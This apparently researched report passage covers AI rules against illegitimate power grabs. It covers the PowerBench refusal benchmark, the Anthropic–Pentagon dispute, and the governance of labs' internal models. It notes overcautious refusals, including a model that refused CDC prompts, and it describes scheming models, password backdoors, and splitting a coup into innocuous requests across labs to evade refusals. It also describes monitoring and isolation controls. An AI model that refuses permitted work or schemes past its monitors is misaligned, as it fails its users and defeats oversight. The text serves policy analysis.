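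Outsiders can read the constitution, but they cannot see the training data or all of the training techniques. Carlsmith hopes that, because the constitution is published, people would at least notice and could protest if Anthropic replaced it with an order to do whatever its chief executive says. He concedes that a company might hide such a change, or that the protest might achieve nothing. The constitution also gives little protection against a backdoor, such as a password that makes the model obey whoever knows it. Carlsmith thinks that ruling this out would require oversight of the whole company.

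OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully match the Spec, and it gives four reasons. Training may lag behind the text, which usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead. Training can accidentally teach something that contradicts the Spec. It cannot cover every situation in real use. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in new situations. The last two are a particular problem for power grabs, because a lab has few real examples to train on and the next attempt may look different from all of them.

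Even a well-trained model has to recognise when a request is part of a power grab. OpenAI points out that a model has only the information in the current interaction, which rarely includes the user's full circumstances or what will happen to the answer. Soldiers ordered to surround parliament know what they are being asked to do, but a model asked to schedule forty vehicles for the same operation may be given only a routing problem.

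OpenAI tests whether its models comply with the Spec using a suite of scenarios that covers as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a small number of examples. It reports broad improvement over successive models, though a small part of that comes from judging older models by newer rules. A suite that broad can provide little evidence about how a model handles one rare kind of request.

### What PowerBench measured

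*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested how 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones, respond to requests for help in shifting power. It defines power as a person's capacity to obtain the outcomes they want, and includes 192 requests of each of four types.

| Type of request | Who gains and who loses | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Self-empowerment | The user gains power and nobody loses any | 3.1% |
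| Disempowerment | Someone else loses power and the user gains none | 14.5% |
| Power grabbing | The user gains power by taking it from someone else | 23.6% |
| Control | Nobody's power changes, but a cautious assistant might refuse for another reason | 20.3% |

The first three types make up 576 power-shifting requests. Their settings range from workplaces and markets to government and diplomacy, and they may affect one person, a group or a whole society. In one power-grabbing request, contributors to a national archive of scholarly work vote on its licensing terms. The board plans to replace that vote with a single appointed officer, and a new PhD graduate asks how to get the job. A typical control request is for a plain account of how some kind of scam works. The power-shifting requests specify no method and give no motive, so neither can be a reason for a model to refuse.

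Each model received each request once, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. Another AI model judged the answers. It counted an answer as a refusal only if nothing significant in it advanced the user's goal, so a lecture followed by real help counted as help.

All 24 models refused power grabbing more often than disempowerment, and disempowerment more often than self-empowerment. The average refusal rate for power grabbing was 6.0 percentage points higher than the sum of the other two (95 percent interval 1.1 to 11.0). Something about taking power for oneself therefore seems to prompt refusals beyond those prompted by the gain and the loss separately. Each type had its own scenarios, so this inference assumes that the scenarios are comparable.

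Models refused to help with 13.8 percent of power grabs when an individual would lose power and 41.3 percent when a society would, while the control showed no such trend. A rule against power grabs ought to produce roughly this pattern, since taking power from a whole society is worse than beating a colleague to a promotion. The models still gave significant help with almost six in ten of the requests aimed at a society.

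The user's existing power had less effect on refusals. Martorell and colleagues detected no difference in refusals between newcomers and already dominant users within any single type, although refusals rose slightly with the user's standing when they pooled the three power-shifting types. A clearer effect might have been preferable, because helping an already dominant user carries a greater risk of concentrating power.

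Individual models varied widely, as this selection shows.

| Model | Power grabs refused | Control requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 53.1% | 35.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 36.5% | 31.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 28.6% | 14.7% |
| Seed 2.1 Turbo (ByteDance) | 24.5% | 9.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 21.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 18.2% | 19.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (Google) | 2.6% | 2.1% |

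PowerBench does not establish whether written rules make models refuse power grabs, because it did not compare models trained with and without any particular rule. Claude Sonnet 5, from the lab with an explicit passage on illegitimate power, refused power grabs about twice as often as control requests, while OpenAI's models refused them slightly less often than the control. But Seed 2.1 Turbo shows an even larger relative gap than Sonnet 5. Models that often refused one type of request also tended to refuse the others, so much of the variation is probably general caution.

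A user whom Grok 4.3 refused could easily take the same request to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which the table shows refused only 5 of the 192 power grabs.

Martorell and colleagues then assigned nationalities to the user and the target, and swapped them. Models were less likely to refuse when a foreign user wanted to take power from an American target than in the reverse case. The odds of refusal were 21 percent lower for disempowerment and 16 percent lower for power grabbing. When nobody stood to lose, models slightly favoured American users. Models showed no overall bias for or against China, though they were more likely to refuse to help a Chinese user take power from China's allies or from neutral countries than the reverse. The biases had the same direction in American and Chinese models.

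The effects are small. When the United States and its allies faced China and its allies, swapping the two sides changed the raw refusal rate by at most 1.7 percentage points. The countries aligned with China are also poorer, less democratic and more often under sanctions, so something other than alliances may explain part of the result. Still, a rule against illegitimate power should depend on how someone gains power and how they would hold it, and nationality is weak evidence of either.

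Models also refused more requests from users who claimed to be AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by using tools or other software. Excluding the health requests, which make little sense for an agent, refusal of power grabs rose from 21.8 to 29.7 percent, while refusal of control requests rose only from 20.3 to 23.3 percent. The bias was stronger when an individual would lose power than when a society would, because models already refused many society-wide power grabs from humans. Some caution about handing power to AI may be desirable, but Martorell and colleagues note that it also gives agents a reason to pose as people.

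A high refusal rate on PowerBench is not necessarily good. None of the power-shifting requests involves illegal means, and many concern everyday ambitions, such as winning a post. OpenAI tells its models to refuse only when its rules require it, so by that standard helping with most of these requests would be correct. PowerBench does not show how a model would respond to someone organising a coup.

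The conditions were also artificial. Martorell and colleagues measured only the first answer to a single message, and a persistent user might get more help from the same model. Many people now use models that reason before answering, and in a preliminary check on eight models, reasoning lowered refusal on average. The percentages also depend on the AI judge. On the power-shifting requests, a second judge counted 12.0 percent of answers from five of the models as refusals, while the first had counted 16.0 percent. The two judges mostly agreed on which conditions raised or lowered refusal of power grabs.

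### A power grab made of lawful requests

The single messages in PowerBench leave out a harder case, in which no individual request looks alarming. For example, a provincial governor might expect to lose the next election, and over eight months four of her staff might ask a model for help.

1. In January an adviser asks for a briefing to persuade legislators that a new elections office, answerable to the governor, should replace a slow panel of judges.
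2. In April a recruiter asks for a job advertisement and an interview scoring sheet that reward commitment to the governor's programme.
3. In June a lawyer asks for a draft rule that lets the head of the office set aside district results with irregular paperwork, so that the final count comes out on time.
4. In August a planner asks for an election calendar in which the deadline for appeals falls before the audit of the results.

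Suppose the province's law allows each of these steps. Each also has an innocent explanation, since panels of judges can be slow and governors do hire people who share their aims. But by the autumn, the governor has a power that none of the four answers gave her by itself: her own appointees can throw out votes from districts that oppose her, and nobody can appeal in time.

A model that judged each message separately would probably help all four times, and for most governors that would be the right decision. OpenAI instructs its models to assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous, and not to question users about their motives to decide whether to refuse. According to the Spec, OpenAI's usage policies prohibit lobbying, so the January request might break the terms of service, but enforcing those terms is OpenAI's job. Anthropic's provision would apply only if Claude could tell where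 the requests were leading. Claude would have the best chance of telling from the June request, because the draft rule would let one official discard votes.

Human staff would also have seen nothing wrong in January. But they talk to one another and read the news, and in August the lawyer may remember what the adviser was working on at the start of the year. A model that serves four separate accounts with no shared memory cannot make that connection. An AI agent that ran the whole project would see more of the pattern, so a careful plotter would divide the work. A lab that reviews its logs, as Forethought recommends, might connect four of its own accounts, but not accounts at four separate labs.

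### Models that the rules leave out

A plotter might also use a model that the published rules do not cover. Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models and acknowledges that some specialised models do not fully fit it. Abiri cites an interview in which the company confirmed that models for the US military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution". He observes that the constitution compares Claude to a soldier with a conscience, but does not govern the version of Claude used by the military. He adds that the limits at issue in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 were in a contract.

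Klaassen and Schroeder (2026) report in *The Code Is Not the Law* that Anthropic's court filings describe the model in government settings as less likely to refuse requests that would be prohibited for civilians. Some difference is reasonable, because armies lawfully do things that a public chatbot should not help with. A military model could still have its own rule against firing on peaceful protesters or helping to overturn an election. Abiri suspects the military models may have no published rules.

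Labs also keep models with fewer restrictions for their own use. OpenAI says "rail free" models, which can produce forbidden content, are very useful for safety testing, and it requires only its publicly deployed models to comply with the Spec. Carlsmith said a constitution should ideally cover a company's internal models, including those trained only to be helpful, and that Anthropic's does not fully do so. A lab could close this gap without waiting for a competitor, or at least publish which models fall outside its specification and who may use them. The gap benefits the people with the best means of seizing power, because lab insiders and armed forces are the most likely users of these models.

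### Who should write the rules

A lab that closed all these gaps would still be a private company deciding what counts as legitimate power, and Abiri argues that it lacks the authority to do so. People in dozens of countries use Claude, but a team in San Francisco chose its values. He calls this a "political community deficit", meaning that no democratic body has the authority to set the principles for AI behaviour. He thinks a thorough constitution can make the problem worse, because it seems to settle questions that the public should still be debating.

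Klaassen and Schroeder make a related objection. Under a state's constitution, different groups write, enforce and interpret the laws, but Anthropic drafts its document, puts it into practice, revises it and decides what it means. The more the company relies on the model's judgement instead of definite rules, they argue, the more authority passes to whoever defines good judgement.

The obvious reply is that somebody has to decide, since labs already offer these models to the public and a model without any rule on power grabs would tend to help whoever asked. Abiri grants that Anthropic has decided thoughtfully, but he answers that publishing a document does not make its authors accountable to the people it affects. He also points to a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to contribute principles for an AI constitution. About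 half of the result overlapped with Anthropic's own version. A model trained on the public's version showed less bias on nine social dimensions than one trained on Anthropic's, and performed as well on language and reasoning tasks. Abiri complains that the 2026 constitution does not mention this work.

The experiment shows that public drafting is feasible, but not that a sample of Americans has the authority to write rules for users elsewhere, or that their version would handle a power grab better. The reply is also stronger for some rules than for others. Few people would object if a lab without a mandate trained its model not to help cancel an election, but the lab would have a much weaker case for deciding which side was legitimate in a disputed succession.

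People at the labs accept part of the criticism. In 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published company principles that oppose concentrating power in a few companies (heise online, *OpenAI redefines its mission*, 2026). OpenAI lets any employee propose changes to the Model Spec and collects public feedback, but its own staff approve the final text. Carlsmith described Anthropic's process as fairly informal and said it might need more structure as these documents become more consequential. He would like elected governments to have a much larger role, and he does not think American democracy alone could represent everyone affected.

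But he also warned that AI controlled solely by a government, without strong checks, would be an obvious route to tyranny. Abiri's alternatives include public participation in drafting, public bodies that interpret the principles case by case, and laws that require labs to train their models accordingly. Any such body responsible for a rule against power grabs would need some independence from the sitting government, because a government that wanted to stay in power illegitimately would have a strong reason to rewrite the rule.

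## Anthropic's refusal of two military uses

In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to loosen its rules so that the department could use Claude for every lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow two uses: mass surveillance of Americans, and weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. The Pentagon removed Claude from its systems and gave the work to Anthropic's competitors, which makes the dispute a real case of substitution.

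### How a contract negotiation became a blacklisting

Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 they had Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its public terms. By January 2026 they allowed, for example, offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. For a long time the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a danger. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

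That autumn the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for commercial AI models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on the two uses. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, extended the demand to all AI companies by requiring an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

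Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February. He praised Claude and called their concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

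Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded publicly two days later in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), giving a different kind of reason for each refusal. He objected to surveillance mostly on principle. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He objected to autonomous weapons mostly on practical grounds, because he thought current models were too unreliable to choose and attack targets without a person. He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and he had offered to help the Pentagon with research on reliability. Anthropic might therefore drop its limit on weapons as models improve, but better models would strengthen its case against surveillance.

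The Pentagon denied wanting either use. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, DW reported. An Anthropic spokesperson said the Pentagon's latest wording would let it disregard the safeguards "at will", according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a god complex* (2026). The article suggested that the dispute might rest on how each side defined "autonomous" and "surveillance". The definitions mattered because Amodei's example of purchased records described a form of mass surveillance that is legal. Under a clause permitting every lawful use, the government's own lawyers would usually decide whether such surveillance was legal.

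On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the undersecretary who had been negotiating for the Pentagon, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal, and Anthropic sued on 9 March.

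### Two laws, two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. It challenged one designation before Lin in California. The other was based on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges under that law.

Lin suspended the government's measures in March and struck most of them down on 27 August. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them in public, and that they had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the designation did not meet the law's definition, which covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The government's conduct also made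 the fear of sabotage hard to believe. Days before calling Anthropic a threat, Hegseth had considered treating it as essential to national security, and agencies later discussed with the company how to use its new model, Mythos.

The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, refused in April to suspend the second designation during an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and on 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the 2018 law does not require bad intent. They considered "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critique from a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court. On their reading, a company could "deny" the operation of a system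 by declining to allow it. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant the law for deliberate, deceptive subversion. She warned that under the majority's definition, a contractor becomes a supply-chain risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce a restriction the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

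The two courts interpreted different statutes, so their statutory rulings are compatible, but their factual findings conflict. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic's speech. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the D.C. Circuit found the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon saw as essential, and that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion.

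The D.C. Circuit's ruling keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain. Lin's ruling lets civilian agencies use Claude and lets military contractors do unrelated business with Anthropic. Neither ruling obliges the Pentagon to buy anything from the company. According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the central point of Lin's decision is that a customer may reject a vendor's terms, but the government may not use its other powers to punish the vendor. Even if Anthropic had won both cases, the Pentagon could have moved its work to a supplier that didn't impose the two limits.

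The litigation was still open in late November. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government had also appealed against Lin's March order, and both sides had agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

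### What actually held the line

The two limits were purely contractual, as Lin noted, and Anthropic's published constitution played no part. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude, and could not alter a model or shut it down once the Pentagon had deployed it. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the system could not block anything.

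Suppose an intelligence office had bought location records for 50 million phones and asked Claude Gov to profile everyone who had attended a protest. This would probably have broken Anthropic's terms. But the company would have found out only if someone had told it, and by then the profiles would exist. Anthropic could then have complained, gone to court or declined to supply the next model.

These facts helped Anthropic in California, where the government had warned that the company might disable Claude in the middle of a war. Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means to do so. But this also means a lab has no way to enforce its limits on a deployed model if it cannot interfere with it.

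Claude's training may have helped enforce Anthropic's refusal. According to Stanciuc, the D.C. Circuit noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. Lin discussed one such incident from 2025, in which the ordinary commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix the problem. The incident did not involve surveillance or weapons, and it is weak evidence that a military model would have refused either.

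Anthropic kept its limits through the negotiation because it was willing to lose the customer. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor. Anthropic later told the court that the full set of penalties could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", though that estimate includes the boycott by contractors, which Lin blocked. A company with weaker finances or less patient investors might have signed.

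The refusal is an action Anthropic clearly owns, because it could decide alone and everyone can see that it did not accept the clause. But the refusal does badly on verification, because Anthropic had no independent way to check whether the Pentagon followed the terms under which it used Claude for about two years.

### Claude in the Iran war, and its replacement

The military kept using Claude after the ban. Abiri's *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* cites several news reports that Claude was the main AI tool of US Central Command during the strikes on Iran in March 2026. Central Command reached it through Maven, a military intelligence platform run by the software company Palantir, and used it to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. Claude was too deeply built into classified systems for the Pentagon to remove it immediately. Hegseth's order had required Anthropic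 to keep supplying it for up to six months, and Amodei had offered to do so.

Anthropic had not refused all targeting work, so this use was consistent with its refusal, provided that people made the decisions to attack. Amodei had written that Anthropic never objected to particular military operations. The Pentagon complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in one of them, but Amodei had confirmed before the ban that the company had no objection.

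The Pentagon took about seven months to replace Claude. In early March its chief information officer told staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports that by June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for classified systems. Michael said on 10 September that about 90 percent of the work had moved, and that everything on Maven had moved months earlier. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he also said Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both.

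By 5 October the Pentagon had stopped using Claude altogether. It had planned to finish removing the model by the end of August but was late because so many systems contained it (정, 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, citing the BBC). Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, then said that Claude had "already been replaced" with no effect on operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

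The terms the replacements agreed to are less clear. Hegseth's January policy applied to every AI contract, so a supplier that signed afterwards would have had to accept the lawful-use clause unless he made an exception. He had also told Anthropic that other vendors would never hold a veto over the Pentagon.

| Supplier | What it supplied, and when | Evidence about limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Announced a deal on 27 February; Maven's users had its models by September | A reported "safety layer" agreed with the Pentagon |
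| xAI | In Pentagon tests by June; Maven's users had Grok by September | The January policy calls for the lawful-use clause |
| Google | In Pentagon tests by June; expanded its military work by October | The January policy calls for the lawful-use clause |

OpenAI's safety layer is hard to judge. Amodei called it "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo, but he was writing about a competitor on the day Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer. A lab could accept a clause permitting all lawful uses and still supply a model that refuses some of them. That might restrain the military more than Anthropic's terms did, because the model itself would block those uses. But the Pentagon could also cite the clause and demand a model that complies. The January policy makes it unlikely that any of these suppliers can forbid a use the Pentagon considers lawful.

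The Pentagon therefore found other suppliers for the work Claude had been doing, and they probably granted the permission Anthropic had withheld. None of this shows that the Pentagon has used a replacement model for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

### Whether the refusal changed anything

Without the dispute, the public would probably not have seen the negotiators' emails or learned how little a lab can observe of its model's military use. The dispute also drew in people who might otherwise have stayed out. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did former service secretaries and retired senior officers, and a group of 149 former judges.

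The refusal also created some difficulty for the government, though how much is uncertain. Months of migration took up staff time, and the Pentagon missed its own deadline. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could match four hours on government systems. But the official blamed features missing from GenAI.mil, such as the ability to build agents, so the comparison is weak evidence of the effect of losing Claude in particular. Michael called it a mistake to have depended on a single model, whoever made it, so the Pentagon might have made part of the change anyway.

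As a precedent, the refusal may discourage other labs more than it encourages them. They now know that one company refused and stayed in business, and that the D.C. Circuit has let the Pentagon exclude a contractor as a security risk over restrictions the contractor stated openly in its terms. Lin's ruling offers some protection against wider retaliation, but a lab's lawyers would have to plan for both rulings.

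Sankar's remark supports the opposite view, that the refusal made almost no difference to the military. He and Michael both had reasons to say so, since Palantir runs Maven and Michael had overseen the break with Anthropic. But even if they are right, this is a poor test of the refusal. Amodei had said that, to Anthropic's knowledge, the two limits had never held back the military's use of its models. If the Pentagon was not doing the forbidden things, it had no reason to change its daily practice when the limits disappeared. It gained the freedom to do those things later without asking a supplier.

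Refusing the Pentagon also became less effective. In February it relied on Claude for its most sensitive work, but by the autumn it could choose among several models. The next lab that objects to a military use will be easier to replace. Forethought recommends a diversity of suppliers as a protection against coups, but that diversity also makes it harder for one supplier to stop a use it objects to.

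### Who should decide

Many of Anthropic's critics think it should not have had this power at all. The D.C. Circuit's majority wrote that the president and the secretary must decide how to balance the risks. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, accepted in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objected to a vendor making itself critical to a mission while reserving control over lawful military uses.

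Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, so the dispute was over the narrower question of whether a seller may attach conditions to its product. Conditions look much less like a veto when the buyer can go elsewhere, as the Pentagon did. But this means the refusal respected the government's authority partly because it could not prevent the two uses. If Claude had been irreplaceable, Anthropic could have prevented more, and Thayer's objection would have been much stronger. The objection also had some force in February, when the Pentagon needed months to stop using Claude.

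In the *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* of March, Lin declined to settle who should decide which uses are safe, calling it a public policy question. Abiri shares the critics' discomfort with leaving the decision to one chief executive, but he would give it to legislatures, treaties and the public rather than to the defence secretary. A clause permitting every lawful use protects people only as well as the law does, and Amodei complained that surveillance law has fallen behind. If Congress banned the warrantless purchase of Americans' records, or required a human decision before any lethal strike, either rule would apply whichever lab's model the Pentagon used.

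## Governing AI systems used inside the lab that built them

Researchers call a lab's use of its own AI models internal deployment. The lab can log every request, but people outside may not even know that the model exists. Internal deployment became a separate governance issue because labs now use their models to do AI research. A model can speed up work on its successors for months before any customer tries it, and the advantage stays with the company that built it.

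### Why release comes too late as a checkpoint

Most AI rules take effect when a company releases a product. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) trace this to product law, which assumes that development ends before use begins and that risk begins when customers get the product. Internal models do not fit these assumptions. Labs often run them with fewer safeguards, including "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. Employees may be able to rewrite a model's standing instructions or connect it to other AI systems, whereas customers use it through a metered interface. Unlike a public chatbot, an internal research system might run code on the lab's servers, read the whole codebase, edit experiments and start training runs.

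An internal model also receives none of the user complaints, academic testing or press attention that a released model attracts, although it helps determine what the lab will release next and how soon.

In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) add a competitive motive. Researchers are a lab's scarcest and most valuable staff. A lab that automates part of their work gets further ahead, and its better models can then automate more. Stix and colleagues expect some labs to release less to protect such a lead, and they think some models may never be used outside the company. Even a lab that doesn't want secrecy for its own sake has good reason to use its best model for its own research first, and little reason to tell anyone.

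### Two threats and five proposals

Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, published *AI Behind Closed Doors* in April 2025. Stix and colleagues wrote that governance of internal deployment seemed to be absent at the time, and they focused on two threats.

In one scenario, a lab loses control of its AI. Some models may scheme, meaning they covertly and strategically pursue goals their developer did not intend. A lab that has not noticed might use such a model for AI research, or even to replace the safety researchers whose job is to detect scheming. The work would give the model more access and computing power, and there would be no outside users to notice odd behaviour.

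In the other, the AI may do just what the lab wants. Research speeds up so much that the company gains economic and political power before anyone outside notices, and democratic institutions weaken, gradually or abruptly. This resembles the exclusive access that Forethought worries about. Insider safeguards restrict the people who might exploit that power, but Apollo worries more that governments would not know the company had it.

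Apollo made five proposals:

1. Labs should extend their safety policies to internal use, and test for scheming before staff start using a model.
2. They should write down who may use each advanced internal model and under what conditions, with wider access only for those who need it.
3. A dedicated team and an oversight board should supervise internal deployment, using technical monitoring and human review.
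4. Labs should give selected outsiders, such as government agencies, a description of each model's capabilities and safeguards before internal use begins.
5. Labs and governments should plan together for emergencies in which the other measures fail.

A lab can own the first three actions because it can carry them out alone. The fourth needs an agency able to receive the information and keep it secret, and the fifth needs a government willing to plan. Stix and colleagues suggest a trade in which governments offer energy and better security in return for openness. They drew on the regulation of dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides, where restrictions on access and disclosure to authorities are common. The comparison supports the general approach, but an AI model, unlike a pesticide, may change between inspections. Apollo had no evidence of how well such controls would work inside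 an AI lab, because little was public about what labs did.

### From training to release at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post from 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Before moving to the next stage, a model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards, according to a Japanese news report on the post, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The table shows one model's path through these stages, with research split into training and use.

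| Step | Who decides | What OpenAI records | Who outside learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | OpenAI, which can halt the model's output centrally | All of the model's output | Nobody, unless OpenAI discloses an incident |
| Research use in isolation | OpenAI, with the same power to halt | All output, including attempts to reach the internet | Nobody, unless OpenAI discloses an incident |
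| Staff use | A safety review inside OpenAI | All use, with special attention to data leaving the company | Officials, where the law requires a report |
| Release | Another safety review inside OpenAI | Most use, plus later investigations across accounts | The public, and outside testers for the most capable models |

During training, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation, because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. Several layers of software and network controls keep the model off the internet. If monitoring detects that the model has got past these controls, the system stops the job and alerts the security team. Staff can also stop a research job from a central "Control Room", which cuts off the model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher's own program has no stop function.

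OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that a lab should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument that aviation and nuclear power use, though OpenAI calls that an aspiration.

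An isolated model can still be put to work. OpenAI gives the example of 10,000 agents working together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. A model can therefore do research on a very large scale before its first safety review and before the lab has to tell any outsider about it.

OpenAI calls staff use a major change in risk. The model can now reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. Before allowing this, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to evade restrictions and how easy it is to monitor. A model is easier to monitor if it writes down its intention to cheat while reasoning. OpenAI also replays records of earlier coding sessions to see how the new model would have acted. An internal Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process.

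These tests can miss problems. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*, reports that OpenAI paused staff use of one long-running model after monitoring revealed behaviour that the earlier tests had not caught, and later restored limited access. This is fairly good evidence for monitoring, but OpenAI itself decided whether the failure was serious, when the model could return and what to tell the public.

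OpenAI's disclosure policy leaves the company discretion over what it publishes. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI investigates every breach of its safeguards, whether or not it caused harm, and discloses breaches when possible and appropriate. Any employee can propose publishing an incident, and the Safety Advisory Group decides if people disagree. This gives staff some influence over what is published, but everyone who decides works for the company.

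OpenAI publishes a system card describing a model's capabilities and safety tests when it releases the model, so a model it never releases might never have one. Anthropic's scaling policy addresses this by requiring the company to publish risk analyses of internal models within 30 days. This is an unusually clear example of an action a lab can own, because anyone can check whether the analysis appeared on time, though it is much harder to check whether it gives a fair picture.

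### What the law requires

Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 passed or proposed laws and found that in most of them "deploy" could mean more than public release. Legislators have since been more explicit. Kwon and Casper compare California's SB 53 (signed in September 2025), New York's RAISE Act (signed that December), and the EU's AI Act with its Code of Practice for general-purpose models, all as they stood in January 2026.

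| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of internal use | Explicit, but the key term "extensively" has no definition | Explicit, with the same undefined term, and only within New York | Likely when a company puts a system into service for its own use |
| Reports | Confidential risk summaries every quarter | Confidential risk summaries every quarter | A general safety framework; a detailed report on each model only when it goes on the market |
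| Updates | Annual review of the lab's framework | Annual review of the lab's framework | A new assessment when capabilities change materially, as the lab judges it |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report at any point in the model's life |
| Other ways to find out | Protection for whistleblowers | A register of developers | — |

Neither state checks the summaries independently or receives the evaluation data behind them. New York's register lists the companies but not their internal models. The EU asks for the most detailed document, but only once a model goes on the market, so it gets none for a model used only inside the lab.

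Kwon and Casper identify three gaps, two of which concern scope and timing. The scope of the duties is unclear, especially the boundary between exempt research and ordinary internal use. Labs also comply at fixed points, while an internal model can change all the time. If a lab retrains its AI research assistant every night on that day's work, and each update changes the model only slightly, the lab may never see a reason for a new assessment. By the end of the quarter, though, the lab's summary could describe a model quite different from the one its researchers are using.

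The remaining gap is that regulators need to know something about a lab's internal models before they can ask useful questions, and most of what they know comes from the lab. A federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials demand code and model weights, but they would have to know which company to investigate, and the bill provides no enforcement against purely internal use. In other dangerous industries, the government gets involved much earlier. Nuclear inspectors work on site, and drug companies submit their trial plans before testing begins.

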